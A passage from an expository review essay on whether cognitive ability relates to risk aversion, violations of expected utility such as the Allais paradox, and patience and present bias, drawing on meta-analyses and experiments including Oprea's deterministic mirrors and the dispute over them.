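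In 2016, Andersson, Holm, Tyran and Wengström found both a negative and a positive correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion. As Lilleholt describes their work, abler people were less risk-averse when 80 percent of the possible answers indicated risk aversion, and more risk-averse when 50 percent did. His dataset gives the correlations as −0.07 and 0.06. Both are small, but neither confidence interval includes zero. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues add that people with lower ability more often chose in random-looking patterns in these experiments.

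Even a balanced list can bias the result, as the second row of the table shows. On a list centred on €150, noise does not affect the apparent value for someone who is indifferent to risk, but most people are risk-averse, and noise pulls their apparent values up towards €150. The person who values the lottery at €120 appears to value it at €126. Careless people therefore appear less risk-averse than careful people with the same preferences.

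By the same reasoning, noise does not obviously explain the German result. The median participant valued the lottery at €80, which is below the middle of the list. If she had filled in every row separately, random errors would have made her look slightly less risk-averse.

The interviewers, however, went down the list one row at a time. When a participant first took a sure amount, they asked whether she would also take all the larger ones, and everyone said yes. A slip towards the sure amount could therefore decide every later row, while a slip towards the lottery affected only one. Suppose someone values the lottery at €100 but, in a random one row out of ten, chooses by flipping a coin. She has a 5 percent chance of wrongly taking the sure amount in each of the first ten rows, so she has about a 40 percent chance of stopping too early. The interviewer's question gave people a chance to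 notice a slip, but if low scorers often failed to notice, they would have appeared more cautious than they were.

Dohmen and colleagues considered confusion unlikely because the choices were simple. They also pointed out that confusion could have the opposite effect in the delay experiment. The later payment was always larger, so someone who overlooked the delay would have seemed very patient.

### What the meta-analyses find

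Lilleholt searched for every experiment that measured both cognitive ability and risk aversion, and pooled the results separately for gambles with only gains, gambles with only losses, and mixed gambles, which can result in either. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues used a narrower set that excluded mixed gambles and tasks in which people learn the odds by trial and error, where learning ability could affect the outcome.

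| Analysis | Studies | Participants | Average correlation between ability and risk aversion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilleholt, gains | 97 | 90,723 | −0.07 | −0.10 to −0.05 |
| Lilleholt, mixed | 41 | 50,936 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Lilleholt, losses | 12 | 4,544 | −0.05 | −0.13 to 0.04 |
| Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues, gains and losses | 30 | 18,422 | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.02 |

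Lilleholt concludes that there is a weak relation for gains, while Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that there is probably none. Their estimates differ much less than their conclusions. When Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues combined all of Lilleholt's data, the average correlation was −0.05, well inside the interval from their own studies. Even the correlation of −0.07 for gains means that only about 52 people in 100 fall on the side of average risk aversion that their ability would suggest. That correlation is less than a third the size of the German one, and of the −0.22 that Lilleholt records for Frederick's hypothetical gambles.

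These averages combine very different results. For gains, the individual correlations run from −0.60 to 0.28, and Lilleholt estimates that 89 percent of the variation between them reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. He could not identify those differences. The relation for gains did not depend on whether people played for real money, which test of ability they took, or how many of the available choices counted as risk-averse.

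Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues found that the correlation between ability and risk aversion depended on the design of the task. They grouped the correlations by how someone choosing at random would appear on each task. The average correlation was −0.10 on tasks where that person would look risk-averse, 0.02 on balanced tasks, and 0.01 on tasks where that person would look risk-seeking. They also estimated that the correlation is 0.26 lower when the risky option always has the higher average payoff than when it never does. They base their claim that ability affects errors and not preferences on these results.

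The researchers infer the claim from the design of the tasks. They cite some measurements of how many errors people made but did not pool them. In one study by Hefti and colleagues, about 6 percent of 672 students in Zurich switched more than once on a price list, and the correlation between multiple switching and the number of Raven's matrices solved was −0.21. That is nearly the same strength as the link between ability and consistency among the truckers.

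The pattern across tasks fits the error explanation only in part. If noise alone explained it, tasks that make someone who chooses at random look risk-seeking should have produced clearly positive correlations, but their average was no higher than that of the balanced tasks. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues suggest that 14 such correlations may be too few to reveal the effect. They also seem to have put the German study in the wrong group. Their text correctly explains that random choices look risk-averse on the study's price list, but their table classifies the list as biased towards risk-seeking. Correcting this would slightly strengthen their case, because without the strongly negative German result the average for the risk-seeking group would rise from 0.01 to about 0.03.

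Their reanalysis of Lilleholt's data is harder to reconcile with his own result. He tested one characteristic at a time within each kind of gamble. They combined the three kinds, allowed for several characteristics at once, and found that the share of risk-averse options mattered, though less than in their own data. They advise caution about this result. The experiments by Andersson and colleagues are better evidence that noise can create a correlation, because they varied the list deliberately, whereas the studies in a meta-analysis also differ in other ways. But correlations of −0.07 and 0.06 do not show that noise can account for one of −0.233.

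### Whether a link survives once noise is removed

Measuring risk aversion without a price list avoids the problem. Dohmen and colleagues also asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Abler people gave higher ratings, even with the full set of controls. The question has no payment rules to misunderstand, so this is the best evidence for a real difference in taste. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues themselves cite research in which self-reports of risk-taking were more stable than behaviour in experiments. Neither meta-analysis counts such evidence, and Lilleholt excluded 111 studies for relying on self-reports. However, the ratings don't record actual choices, and abler people may call themselves risk-takers because they are more confident or because their past risks turned out well.

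Researchers can also keep the lotteries and estimate each person's tastes and errors together. Such models treat a stable pattern of choices as taste, and different answers to nearly identical problems as error. Tomáš Jagelka did this for risk and delay, according to the abstract quoted in *Are Economists' Preferences Psychologists' Personality Traits?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Measures of ability and personality explained up to 60 percent of the variation in people's average preferences and in their capacity to choose consistently. The outcomes people preferred were related to their personality, and the mistakes they made were related to their cognitive skill.

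This contradicts the German study on personality as well as on ability. Dohmen and colleagues found no significant relation between risk aversion and any of the five main personality traits, and controlling for the traits barely changed their result for ability. However, they measured each trait with only three questions, and they measured risk aversion by a single switching point, which reflected both taste and error.

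Chavez Padilla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, reached a conclusion close to Jagelka's with data on Chinese schoolchildren. They distinguish two kinds of randomness, which are related in their model. Deliberation noise is error in weighing the options, so it matters most when the options are nearly equal in value. Guessing is choosing without weighing the options, so it can lead a child to take a much worse one. IQ and personality had only weak direct effects on the children's risk preferences, but strong effects on their deliberation noise and guessing.

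They also found that some of the random part of a child's choices persisted from one choice to the next. This is a problem for the coin-flip model, which Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues adopt for simplicity, because it treats every error as independent. A persistent error looks just like a preference, and asking more questions of the same kind will not average it out. Any division of behaviour into taste and error therefore depends partly on what the model assumes about errors.

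A single price list can also mislead by covering only one size of gamble. In the Chinese data, girls were less risk-averse than boys when the gambles were small and more risk-averse when they were large. A study with only one size of gamble would have found a difference in one direction and missed the reversal.

I think the evidence favours error as the main explanation on price lists. Two very different methods, varying the list and modelling the errors, both connect ability with noise. Only the self-ratings point clearly towards taste, but the "weak direct effects" on preferences mean that a small difference in taste remains possible.

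### Whether caution over small sums is itself a mistake

Suppose abler people really are less risk-averse. This could still be a matter of better reasoning rather than taste, because under expected utility it is hard to justify much caution over a few hundred euros. Take someone with €100,000 whose utility is the logarithm of her total wealth. This makes her quite averse to large risks, since she would refuse an even chance of doubling her wealth or losing half of it unless someone added a little to the prize. But the German lottery changes her wealth by at most 0.3 percent, and she would value it at:

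√(100,000 × 100,300) − 100,000 ≈ €149.89

She is almost indifferent to risk for such a small gamble. People who value the lottery at €80 are probably judging it by itself instead of as a small addition to everything they own, which psychologists call narrow bracketing. Lilleholt and Dohmen et al. both suggest that abler people may do less of this, because it takes mental effort to consider a choice together with the rest of one's finances.

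Narrow bracketing need not show up as inconsistency within an experiment. Someone whose utility is the square root of the prize alone would value the lottery at €75, close to the German median, and could satisfy every axiom of expected utility on every row. Her inconsistency would appear only when she ranked the same final outcomes differently because they were described as changes from different starting points.

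If abler people avoided this mistake altogether, they should have switched at or near €150 much more often than others. Dohmen and colleagues found that only about 3 percent more people did so in the top quarter on the symbol test than in the bottom quarter. Instead, the whole range of switching points was higher among abler people. For the median participant, an extra standard deviation of ability raised the value of the lottery from €80 to about €92, still far from €149.89.

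## Violations of expected utility theory and who commits them

To find violations of expected utility theory, researchers look for pairs of choices that no attitude to risk can explain, because taking a sure amount over a gamble is by itself consistent with the theory. The best-known pairs test the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers X to Y must also prefer a gamble that gives X with probability *p* to one that gives Y with the same probability, if both give Z otherwise.

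### The Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais published the most famous counterexample to expected utility theory in 1953. It consists of two choices, one between gambles A and B and the other between gambles C and D. The gambles are easiest to compare when each is described as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
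| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B and then D over C, which violates independence. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

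The algebra gives the same result. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, then:

- Choosing A over B means that u(1m) > 0.89·u(1m) + 0.10·u(5m), so 0.11·u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m).
- Choosing D over C means that 0.10·u(5m) > 0.11·u(1m).

No utility function satisfies both conditions, however little someone values the extra four million. Choosing A and C, or B and D, fits expected utility theory. The other two combinations violate it.

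Some economists defend the choice of A and D. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 will know that she gave up a guaranteed million, while someone who picks D will probably win nothing either way. If regret counts as part of the outcome, winning nothing is worse in B than in D, and the two choices no longer conflict. But one could excuse almost any violation this way, by adding a feeling to one of the outcomes. A more direct test is to show people the axiom and see whether they give up these choices.

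### Related violations

The common-ratio effect is a similar reversal. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four. The first choice implies that u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000), and the second implies the opposite.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory explains both reversals by probability weighting, a tendency to act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. For example, someone with this tendency might value a 10 percent chance of $25 at $4, though it pays $2.50 on average, and a 90 percent chance of $25 at $20, though it pays $22.50 on average. In the Allais problem, going from a 99 percent chance of winning something to certainty then matters more to such a person than going from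 10 to 11 percent.

People can also fail to reduce compound lotteries, which means they value a lottery played in stages differently from a single-stage lottery with the same prizes and overall odds. For example, winning $100 if two coin tosses both come up heads is equivalent to a 25 percent chance of $100, so someone who would pay more for one than for the other is responding to the description.

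### Who makes the Allais choices

In *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues (2015) gave 1,199 Japanese twins aged 20 to 47 the Allais problem with hypothetical prizes, using ¥100 million in place of $1 million. For comparison, they cite results from American students and from a representative survey of Dutch people published in 2012.

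| Choices | Fits expected utility | Japanese twins | Dutch survey | American students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | No | 49% | 34% | 44% |
| B and D | Yes | 26% | 30% | 42% |
| A and C | Yes | 18% | 20% | 8% |
| B and C | No | 6% | 16% | 7% |

In all three groups, participants chose A and D at least twice as often as B and C. People flipping a coin would violate the theory half the time, which is close to the actual rate, but they would choose the two pairs equally often. Simple slips cannot explain the imbalance either. Under expected utility, the difference in value between A and B equals the difference between C and D, so someone equally prone to slips in both problems should produce the two violations equally often. It is also hard to explain by slips why most people in every group chose A and most chose D. Badly ordered preferences would produce this kind of repeated violation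 in one direction.

About half of the twin pairs had taken a full intelligence test. Among these twins, those who chose B and D scored significantly higher than those who chose A and C, though both patterns fit expected utility. The B and D group did not score significantly higher than those who chose A and D, the classic violation. People who chose B and C had the lowest scores, and Shikishima and colleagues think they were probably answering at random. In this sample, higher ability was associated with choosing the gamble that paid more on average in both problems, but not clearly with obeying independence.

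The study also used the twins to estimate genetic influence. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so identical twins should be more alike in traits that genes influence. The researchers estimated that genetic differences accounted for 36 percent of the variation in whether people chose B and D, and 23 percent of the variation in whether they chose A and D. These estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent intervals of 19 to 51 and 8 to 37 percent. Growing up in the same family seemed to make no difference.

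A genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic differences affect two traits. It was 0.34 between IQ and choosing B and D, and 0.57 when only the spatial part of the test was used. It was 0.07 between IQ and choosing A and D, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.37. The 0.34 correlation implies only a modest link in behaviour. Even if genes explained all the variation in IQ, the genetic link could contribute at most 0.34 × √0.36, or about 0.20, to the correlation between IQ and the tendency to choose B and D. The genetic correlation also doesn't explain why the two are linked. As Shikishima and colleagues point out, people whose genes favour high test scores may get more education, which makes them more likely to learn about expected utility.

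However, two answers are a crude measure of a person. When 174 of the participants answered again four months later, the agreement rate was 0.68. If this is the share who made the same pair of choices, chance would have produced about 0.34, so agreement exceeded chance by only about half of the possible amount. Such an unreliable measure could hide a real link between ability and the classic violation.

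Earlier studies found no robust link either. In one by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, students with high SAT scores chose D somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). Choosing D is also a sign of consistency only if the person chose B.

The Dutch survey measured education instead of ability, and its results depended on the size of the prizes. With prizes of €1 million and €5 million, about half of the participants violated expected utility, and education made no difference. With prizes of €5 and €25, the rate fell to 20 percent when the prizes were hypothetical and 26 percent when they were real, and better educated people committed fewer violations. Unemployed people and people with low incomes committed more.

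Education may make people more consistent only with amounts they are used to. But smaller prizes also make B and D more attractive, because few people mind risking €5 for a chance of €25. Anyone who always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff automatically satisfies independence. The better educated participants may therefore have been more consistent because they were more willing to take small risks, which is a difference in taste or in how they think about small sums.

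### An index of distance from expected utility

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, measure how far a person's choices are from expected utility theory, not just whether she violates it. They apply their index to budget experiments like the Dutch one, where the CCEI tests only whether her choices fit a consistent ranking of the options.

Suppose points in the first account cost twice as much as points in the second, but a participant puts more points in the first. A risk-averse person who follows expected utility would never do this when the odds are equal, since an extra point is worth no more to her in the fuller account. Her choice fits the theory only if she believes the first account is at least twice as likely to pay. The index, *e*, is the smallest number such that a single utility function can explain all her choices when the researchers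 may change the odds on each budget by a factor of up to 1 + *e*. In the example, *e* is at least 1. The researchers could instead suppose that she misread the relative prices or that her utility fluctuated, and they prove that all three approaches give the same number.

They calculated the index for the Dutch adults in Choi and colleagues' experiment and for two large American samples. Only five of the 3,724 participants made choices that fit expected utility exactly. The median *e* in the Dutch sample was 2.73, so the typical participant made at least one choice that fits the theory only if the odds are changed by a factor of 3.73. People with a perfect CCEI varied as much on this index as everyone else. A single bad choice can determine a person's score, but removing the worst one or two choices did not change the general results.

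People who solved at least two CRT problems followed expected utility theory more closely than those who solved one or none (t = −3.16, p = 0.002). Given the sample size, this t-value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.10, meaning that about 53 people in 100 would be on the same side of the average on both measures. People who were faster on a numerical Stroop task, in which they reported how many digits a number such as 888 contains, also followed the theory more closely (correlation of about 0.08). More educated people followed it more closely in the Dutch sample, but the difference was not significant in either American sample.

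These links are smaller than the correlation of 0.193 between the CRT and the CCEI, although dividing people into two groups discards some information. They also provide little evidence about the independence axiom. Echenique and colleagues found that people with a high *e* often put more points in the more expensive account, which is a dominated choice. The link with CRT scores may therefore arise because people who do well on the test notice which account is cheaper, as Chen and colleagues' results from China suggest.

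### Whether difficulty explains probability weighting

Someone who overweights small chances may really care about them more than the odds warrant, or may find gambles hard to value. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber favour the second explanation. They study cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether her decision was the best one. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) reports that they measured this doubt directly and also made some problems harder. They conclude that much of probability weighting arises because people respond too little to the details of problems they find difficult.

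Such uncertainty could work like random errors on a price list, which pull apparent values towards the middle. If it pulls someone's valuations of gambles on a $25 prize a fifth of the way towards $12.50, she will value a 10 percent chance of winning at $4.50 instead of $2.50, and a 90 percent chance at $20.50 instead of $22.50. She will appear to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, although she has no special attitude towards either.

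Oprea tested whether the pattern depends on risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes containing money, such as 90 boxes with $25 and 10 with nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the riskless version, which he calls a deterministic mirror, it paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 in this example. Participants saw nearly the same information in both versions, but the mirror involved no risk, so their attitudes toward risk gave them no reason to value it at anything other than $22.50.

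In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and the 12 corresponding mirrors. In the lotteries they showed what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern: they valued unlikely gains and likely losses as if they enjoyed risk, and likely gains and unlikely losses as if they disliked it. In the mirrors, this pattern was 97 percent as strong as in the lotteries, and loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, was about 80 percent as strong.

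The same people tended to make both kinds of error. The strength of these patterns in a person's lottery valuations correlated at 0.62 with their strength in that person's mirror valuations. The patterns were also stronger among people who decided quickly, gave different answers to repeated problems, doubted their own decisions or did badly on the CRT. Oprea concludes that probability weighting and loss aversion are largely mistakes that people make when something is hard to value. He also cites studies that link departures from average payoffs to cognitive ability, including research by Choi, Kim, Lee and Lee on probability weighting.

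When he repeated the experiment with 113 undergraduates and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both versions. It was 82 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was only 54 percent as strong. This fits the idea that ability and effort reduce the errors, but it also means that more of the remaining pattern could be a real response to risk.

### The dispute over Oprea's experiment

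Valuing the mirrors correctly requires understanding that they are not lotteries. Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75 percent of participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. These participants also gave very noisy answers. They made dominated choices 5 to 10 times as often as people in previous studies, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 more highly than a 90 percent chance.

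The other 25 percent mostly valued the mirrors correctly and valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Banki and colleagues found a similar difference between how people valued lotteries and mirrors in the groups most likely to understand the instructions, including students and people with higher CRT scores. They conclude that confusion made the results of the two tasks look alike.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that this result depends on medians. Among participants without comprehension errors, he finds that the average valuation of the mirrors still shows the pattern. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, answers that averages describe few of these people. For the mirror of a 10 percent chance of $25, only about 3 percent gave a valuation near the average. When he counted people instead, most valued the lotteries above their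 average payoff when the gain was unlikely and below it when the gain was more likely. Valuations of the mirrors did not show this pattern. He accepts that some participants who answered every comprehension question correctly still misvalued the mirrors as prospect theory would predict, but attributes this to remaining confusion and random answers.

Simonsohn has the stronger argument about averages. A mirror worth $2.50 can be undervalued by at most $2.50 but overvalued by up to $22.50, so a few careless answers will raise the average even if everyone else is correct. However, showing that confused people behave alike in both tasks doesn't show that their lottery valuations express a taste for risk, because their answers are poor evidence of taste in either task.

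The two sides also disagree less about prospect theory than their exchange suggests. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies that he rejected it as a description of behaviour. His claim is about whether that behaviour reflects preferences or mistakes. If people overweight small probabilities by mistake, a financial adviser should help them stop, but if they care about small chances in themselves, the adviser should respect that.

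The findings on ability are compatible. People with higher CRT scores showed the pattern more weakly in Oprea's data and distinguished better between lotteries and mirrors in Banki and colleagues' study. Higher ability may therefore remove the part of probability weighting that comes from confusion or haste but leave a part that appears only under risk.

That remaining part could still be an error. Someone who understands a mirror can work out its value by multiplication, but she can't calculate how much a lottery is worth to her. Oprea cites experiments by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues in which people made more mistakes on problems involving risk than on equivalent problems without it. He also cites evidence that probability weighting and the Allais paradox decline or disappear with experience, which would be surprising if they reflected settled tastes.

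## Patience and consistency over time

In exponential discounting, the standard economic model of waiting, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay. A reward of size *A* that arrives after *D* days is worth *A* × δ^*D*, where δ is a number below 1 that is lower for more impatient people. Delaying two rewards by the same number of days multiplies both values by the same factor, so it cannot change which is worth more. A person who follows this model therefore never reverses a plan, even if they halve the value of a reward for each year of waiting.

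People's choices usually fit a hyperbolic formula better, in which the reward is worth *A* ÷ (1 + *kD*). Suppose *k* is 0.1 a day and someone chooses between 50 today and 80 in ten days. To her the 80 is worth 80 ÷ 2, or 40, so she takes the 50. If both rewards are thirty days further away, the 50 is worth 12.5 and the 80 is worth 16, so she prefers the 80. But once the 50 is less than about seven days away, she will prefer the 50 again.

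| Type of discounting | 50 today | 80 in 10 days | 50 in 30 days | 80 in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.1 a day | 50 | 40 | 12.5 | 16 |
| Exponential, value halves every 10 days | 50 | 40 | 6.25 | 5 |

The exponential discounter in the table is just as impatient about the first pair of rewards and even more impatient about the second, but she takes the 50 both times.

*Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* (Keidel, Rramani and colleagues, 2021) also describes a quasi-hyperbolic formula, in which δ represents patience and β the pull of the present. An immediate reward keeps its full value, while a reward of amount *A* after a delay *D* is worth *A* × β × δ^*D*. A β below 1 is called present bias. If β is 0.6 and δ is almost 1, a person prefers 50 today to 80 in ten days, which is worth about 48. If both rewards are delayed by another thirty days, β reduces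 the value of both and the person prefers the 80. If higher ability goes with a higher δ, abler people are more patient, but only a β closer to 1 would make them less prone to such reversals.

### How closely patience follows intelligence

*Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) pooled 26 results from 24 studies. The average correlation between intelligence and discounting was −0.23, almost the same as the correlation between ability and risk aversion in the German study. The link was weaker in studies where chance decided whether a participant was paid or which choice counted. It did not depend on the type of intelligence tested or how researchers measured discounting, and Shamosh and Gray found no sign of publication bias.

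Measurement error makes the correlation between discounting and intelligence look weaker than it is. Keidel and colleagues report that measures of discounting have retest correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 over periods of up to a year. If reliability is 0.65 for discounting and 0.8 for intelligence, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be about −0.32.

*Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality* (Yeh, Myerson and Green, 2020) questions whether the meta-analysis applies to adults in general. More than half of its studies tested children, and only three tested adults from outside special groups such as psychiatric patients. One of those three found a significant correlation. Yeh and colleagues therefore analysed data on 1,206 American adults aged 22 to 37. The participants had taken 11 cognitive tests and made hypothetical choices between money now and either $200 or $40,000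 after delays of one month to ten years. General ability correlated with patience at 0.21 for the smaller amount and 0.25 for the larger, about as strongly as in the meta-analysis.

The Global Preference Survey covers far more people but measures ability less well. Respondents rated themselves from 0 to 10 on the statement "I am good at math". The patience measure combined a self-rating of willingness to wait with five hypothetical choices between money today and more money in a year. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* reports that, among about 78,500 people in 76 countries, those with higher maths ratings were more patient. The relation was positive and statistically significant in almost all of the countries. People at the top of the maths scale were about 0.28 standard deviations more patient than those at the bottom.

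Some of this may reflect how people use rating scales. The same maths rating predicted trust in other people twice as strongly as it predicted patience, and the survey measured trust with a single self-rating. People who tend to pick high numbers would appear good at maths, trusting and patient. This is unlikely to explain the whole link with patience, because choices about money made up 71 percent of the patience measure. The survey also used only one delay, so it cannot show whether anyone's preferences would reverse.

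### Possible reasons for the link

One possible reason is that working memory, the ability to hold information while using it, helps people keep a distant reward in mind. Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues tested this idea with memory tasks and brain imaging in *Individual differences in delay discounting*, and other researchers cite their work as evidence that intelligence, working memory and discounting involve shared brain processes. But in Yeh and colleagues' much larger sample, a working memory test correlated with patience at only about 0.1, and the correlation was no longer significant after they controlled for income and education. Conscientiousness and a test of ignoring distractions had almost no relation to patience. Vocabulary was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.27. These results don't fit the idea that abler people wait because they have more self-control.

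Income could also matter, since someone who needs cash this week has a good reason to take a smaller sum now. For the tests that predicted patience, controlling for income and education reduced the average correlation from 0.18 to 0.12. This adjustment may be too large, because ability helps people get more education and higher incomes, or too small, because annual household income is a poor measure of whether someone is short of money today.

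Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012), in *Who is "Behavioral"?*, checked whether distrust or trouble with arithmetic could explain the link between maths ability and patience among Chilean high school students. The students chose between 500 pesos now, worth about 80 US cents, and amounts from 450 to 950 pesos in a week. In the first experiment, a maths score one standard deviation higher raised the probability of making only patient choices by about a third of its average level. Distrust could not explain this, because 90 of the 92 students said they had expected to get the delayed money, and the other two had above-average maths ability. Trouble with arithmetic could not explain it either, because the choices only required students to see which number was larger, and in the second experiment just 3 of 81 preferred 450 pesos in a week to 500 now.

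Benjamin and colleagues classify impatience over a single week as a mistake, although it can be consistent. Someone indifferent between 500 pesos now and 550 in a week discounts by about 9 percent a week. If she discounted at that rate every week, she would value $100 in a year at about 70 cents today. Hardly anyone wants to discount the future that steeply, so she is probably treating the week as a special case or thinking about what she could buy that day. Students with higher cognitive ability may be better at avoiding this, which would show better judgement but not more consistent choices.

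### Errors that look like hyperbolic discounting

Random or careless valuation can also produce a hyperbolic pattern. Suppose someone discounts exponentially at 10 percent a year. She should value $100 in one year at $90 and $100 in ten years at about $35. If she finds such valuations hard and moves each a third of the way towards $50, she will answer about $77 and $40. Her answers imply a discount rate of 23 percent over one year but only 9 percent a year over ten. She looks more impatient over short delays than long ones, though her underlying preference is exponential.

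Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested this explanation in *Complexity and Time*, using a version of Oprea's mirrors in which nobody had to wait. For example, they asked people to value $50 "shrunk" by 4 percent 12 times, with the result paid immediately. The right answer is $30.64, whatever a person's attitude to waiting. The 500 online participants valued both these mirrors and the corresponding delayed payments.

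People undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. The implied annual discount rate fell by 4.8 percentage points for every 12 additional steps in the mirrors, compared with 5.6 points for each additional year of real delay. When the researchers fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the mirror valuations, they estimated a β of 0.85, which would normally count as strong evidence of present bias.

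Two further experiments link the pattern to difficulty. Among 645 people who valued only delayed payments, the pattern was a tenth as strong in decisions that people felt sure of and did not contradict when asked again. It became stronger when the researchers wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, such as "(6*2/3-3) years", and gave people 25 seconds to answer.

Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90 percent of the fall in impatience over longer delays. I think they are too confident in that figure, because doubt can also come from conflicting desires. Someone torn between spending and saving may be unsure of her answer because she is tempted to spend now. The mirrors are better evidence, but they require repeated multiplication, while a person judging a real delay may just consider how much she minds waiting.

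The same people's valuations of mirrors and delays correlated at 0.34, close to the correlation between people's answers to identical delay questions months apart. Both tasks used the same price lists, so some of this correlation could come from a habit of switching near the same row. But that habit would also be an error rather than a preference about time.

Participants might also have been confused about which task they were doing, as Banki and colleagues argue about Oprea's lotteries. Enke and colleagues reduced this risk by basing their main comparison on the task each person did first. People who started with the mirrors did not yet know that they would face delays.

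The choices about long delays were hypothetical. A separate experiment with real food-delivery vouchers found the same link between doubt and hyperbolic choices, but only for delays of up to a year. In the published version, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) state their hypothesis for discount rates over money, so the results may not apply to food, effort or cigarettes. Experiments in which people divide a sum between two dates, instead of filling in a price list, often find almost no present bias.

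### Whether abler people reverse fewer plans

Researchers can look for reversals on a single day by asking people to choose between two dated rewards, then asking again with both rewards delayed by the same amount. A person whose choice never changes has stationary preferences. Researchers can also wait until the earlier date arrives and ask again about the same rewards on the same dates. A person who makes the same choice then is time-consistent.

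Preferences can be time consistent without being stationary. Someone whose rent is due tomorrow may prefer a payment of 50 today to 80 in ten days, but prefer 80 in forty days to 50 in thirty. Her preferences aren't stationary, but they are time consistent if she still chooses the 80 after thirty days, when no rent is due. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement of rationality, while stationarity has none.

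In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) applied both tests to first-year students at the University of British Columbia. At least half were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of the consistent students had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students also had stationary preferences, so their choices must have changed for some reason other than present bias, such as a change in tastes or circumstances. If exactly half the students were consistent, the one-day test would have given the wrong result for nearly four in ten of them.

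When Enke and colleagues moved both dates back by four or six months in the one-day test, the implied annual discount rate for delayed payments fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points. The fall was no larger among people who doubted their answers or faced more complicated descriptions, and in the mirrors the rate rose. The errors that make discounting look hyperbolic therefore do not seem to cause preference reversals when both dates are moved back. If ability mainly reduces those errors, more able people should look less hyperbolic without necessarily being less present-biased.

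Direct evidence on ability and present bias is thin. Sofianos lists greater patience among the consistent findings on intelligence, but calls the evidence on biased decisions mixed. In their second experiment, Benjamin and colleagues also offered the 81 students a choice between money in four weeks and money in five. Maths scores predicted patience when the earlier payment was "now", but not significantly when both payments were weeks away. The difference between these two relations, which might suggest that abler students were less present-biased, was not statistically significant, and abler students did not make significantly fewer present-biased choices.

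An experiment with 81 people has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.3 or stronger, so this one could easily have missed a moderate link. The students who chose money "now" also had to wait until lunch the next day, which may have made the immediate option less tempting. By contrast, the truckers with better cognitive skills were more patient over both short and long periods, which suggests a general difference in patience.

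Ackert, Deaves and colleagues (2020) found that people with higher emotional intelligence (skill at understanding and managing emotions) showed less present bias. For IQ, they emphasise that people with higher scores made choices that fit expected utility theory more closely.

Counting reversals can also make patient people look more consistent than they are. A hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 0.01 instead of 0.1 values 80 in ten days at about 73, so she prefers it to 50 today and still prefers it when both rewards are delayed by another thirty days. An experiment with only these amounts would record no reversal. But if the later reward were 54, she would take the 50 today and switch to the 54 if both were delayed by thirty days. To find out whether people with higher cognitive ability are more consistent, researchers need to offer each person amounts close to her point of indifference.

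Ability may matter more for transitivity. Suppose someone values $50 in a year the same as $40 in six months, and $40 in six months the same as $32 now, but when asked directly values the $50 at $36 now. These answers are intransitive because no single ranking fits all three. Enke and colleagues found this pattern only among people who doubted their valuations, and it was just as strong in the mirrors. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber also link such doubt to intransitive choices, and report that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

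## Reasoning biases, the Cognitive Reflection Test and dysrationalia

Psychologists study irrationality mainly through biases, which are errors that people tend to make in the same direction. Some biases are direct evidence of incoherent preferences. For example, if rewording a problem changes which option a person prefers, no single ranking fits both answers. Other biases involve logic or probability, and someone who has them can still rank options consistently.

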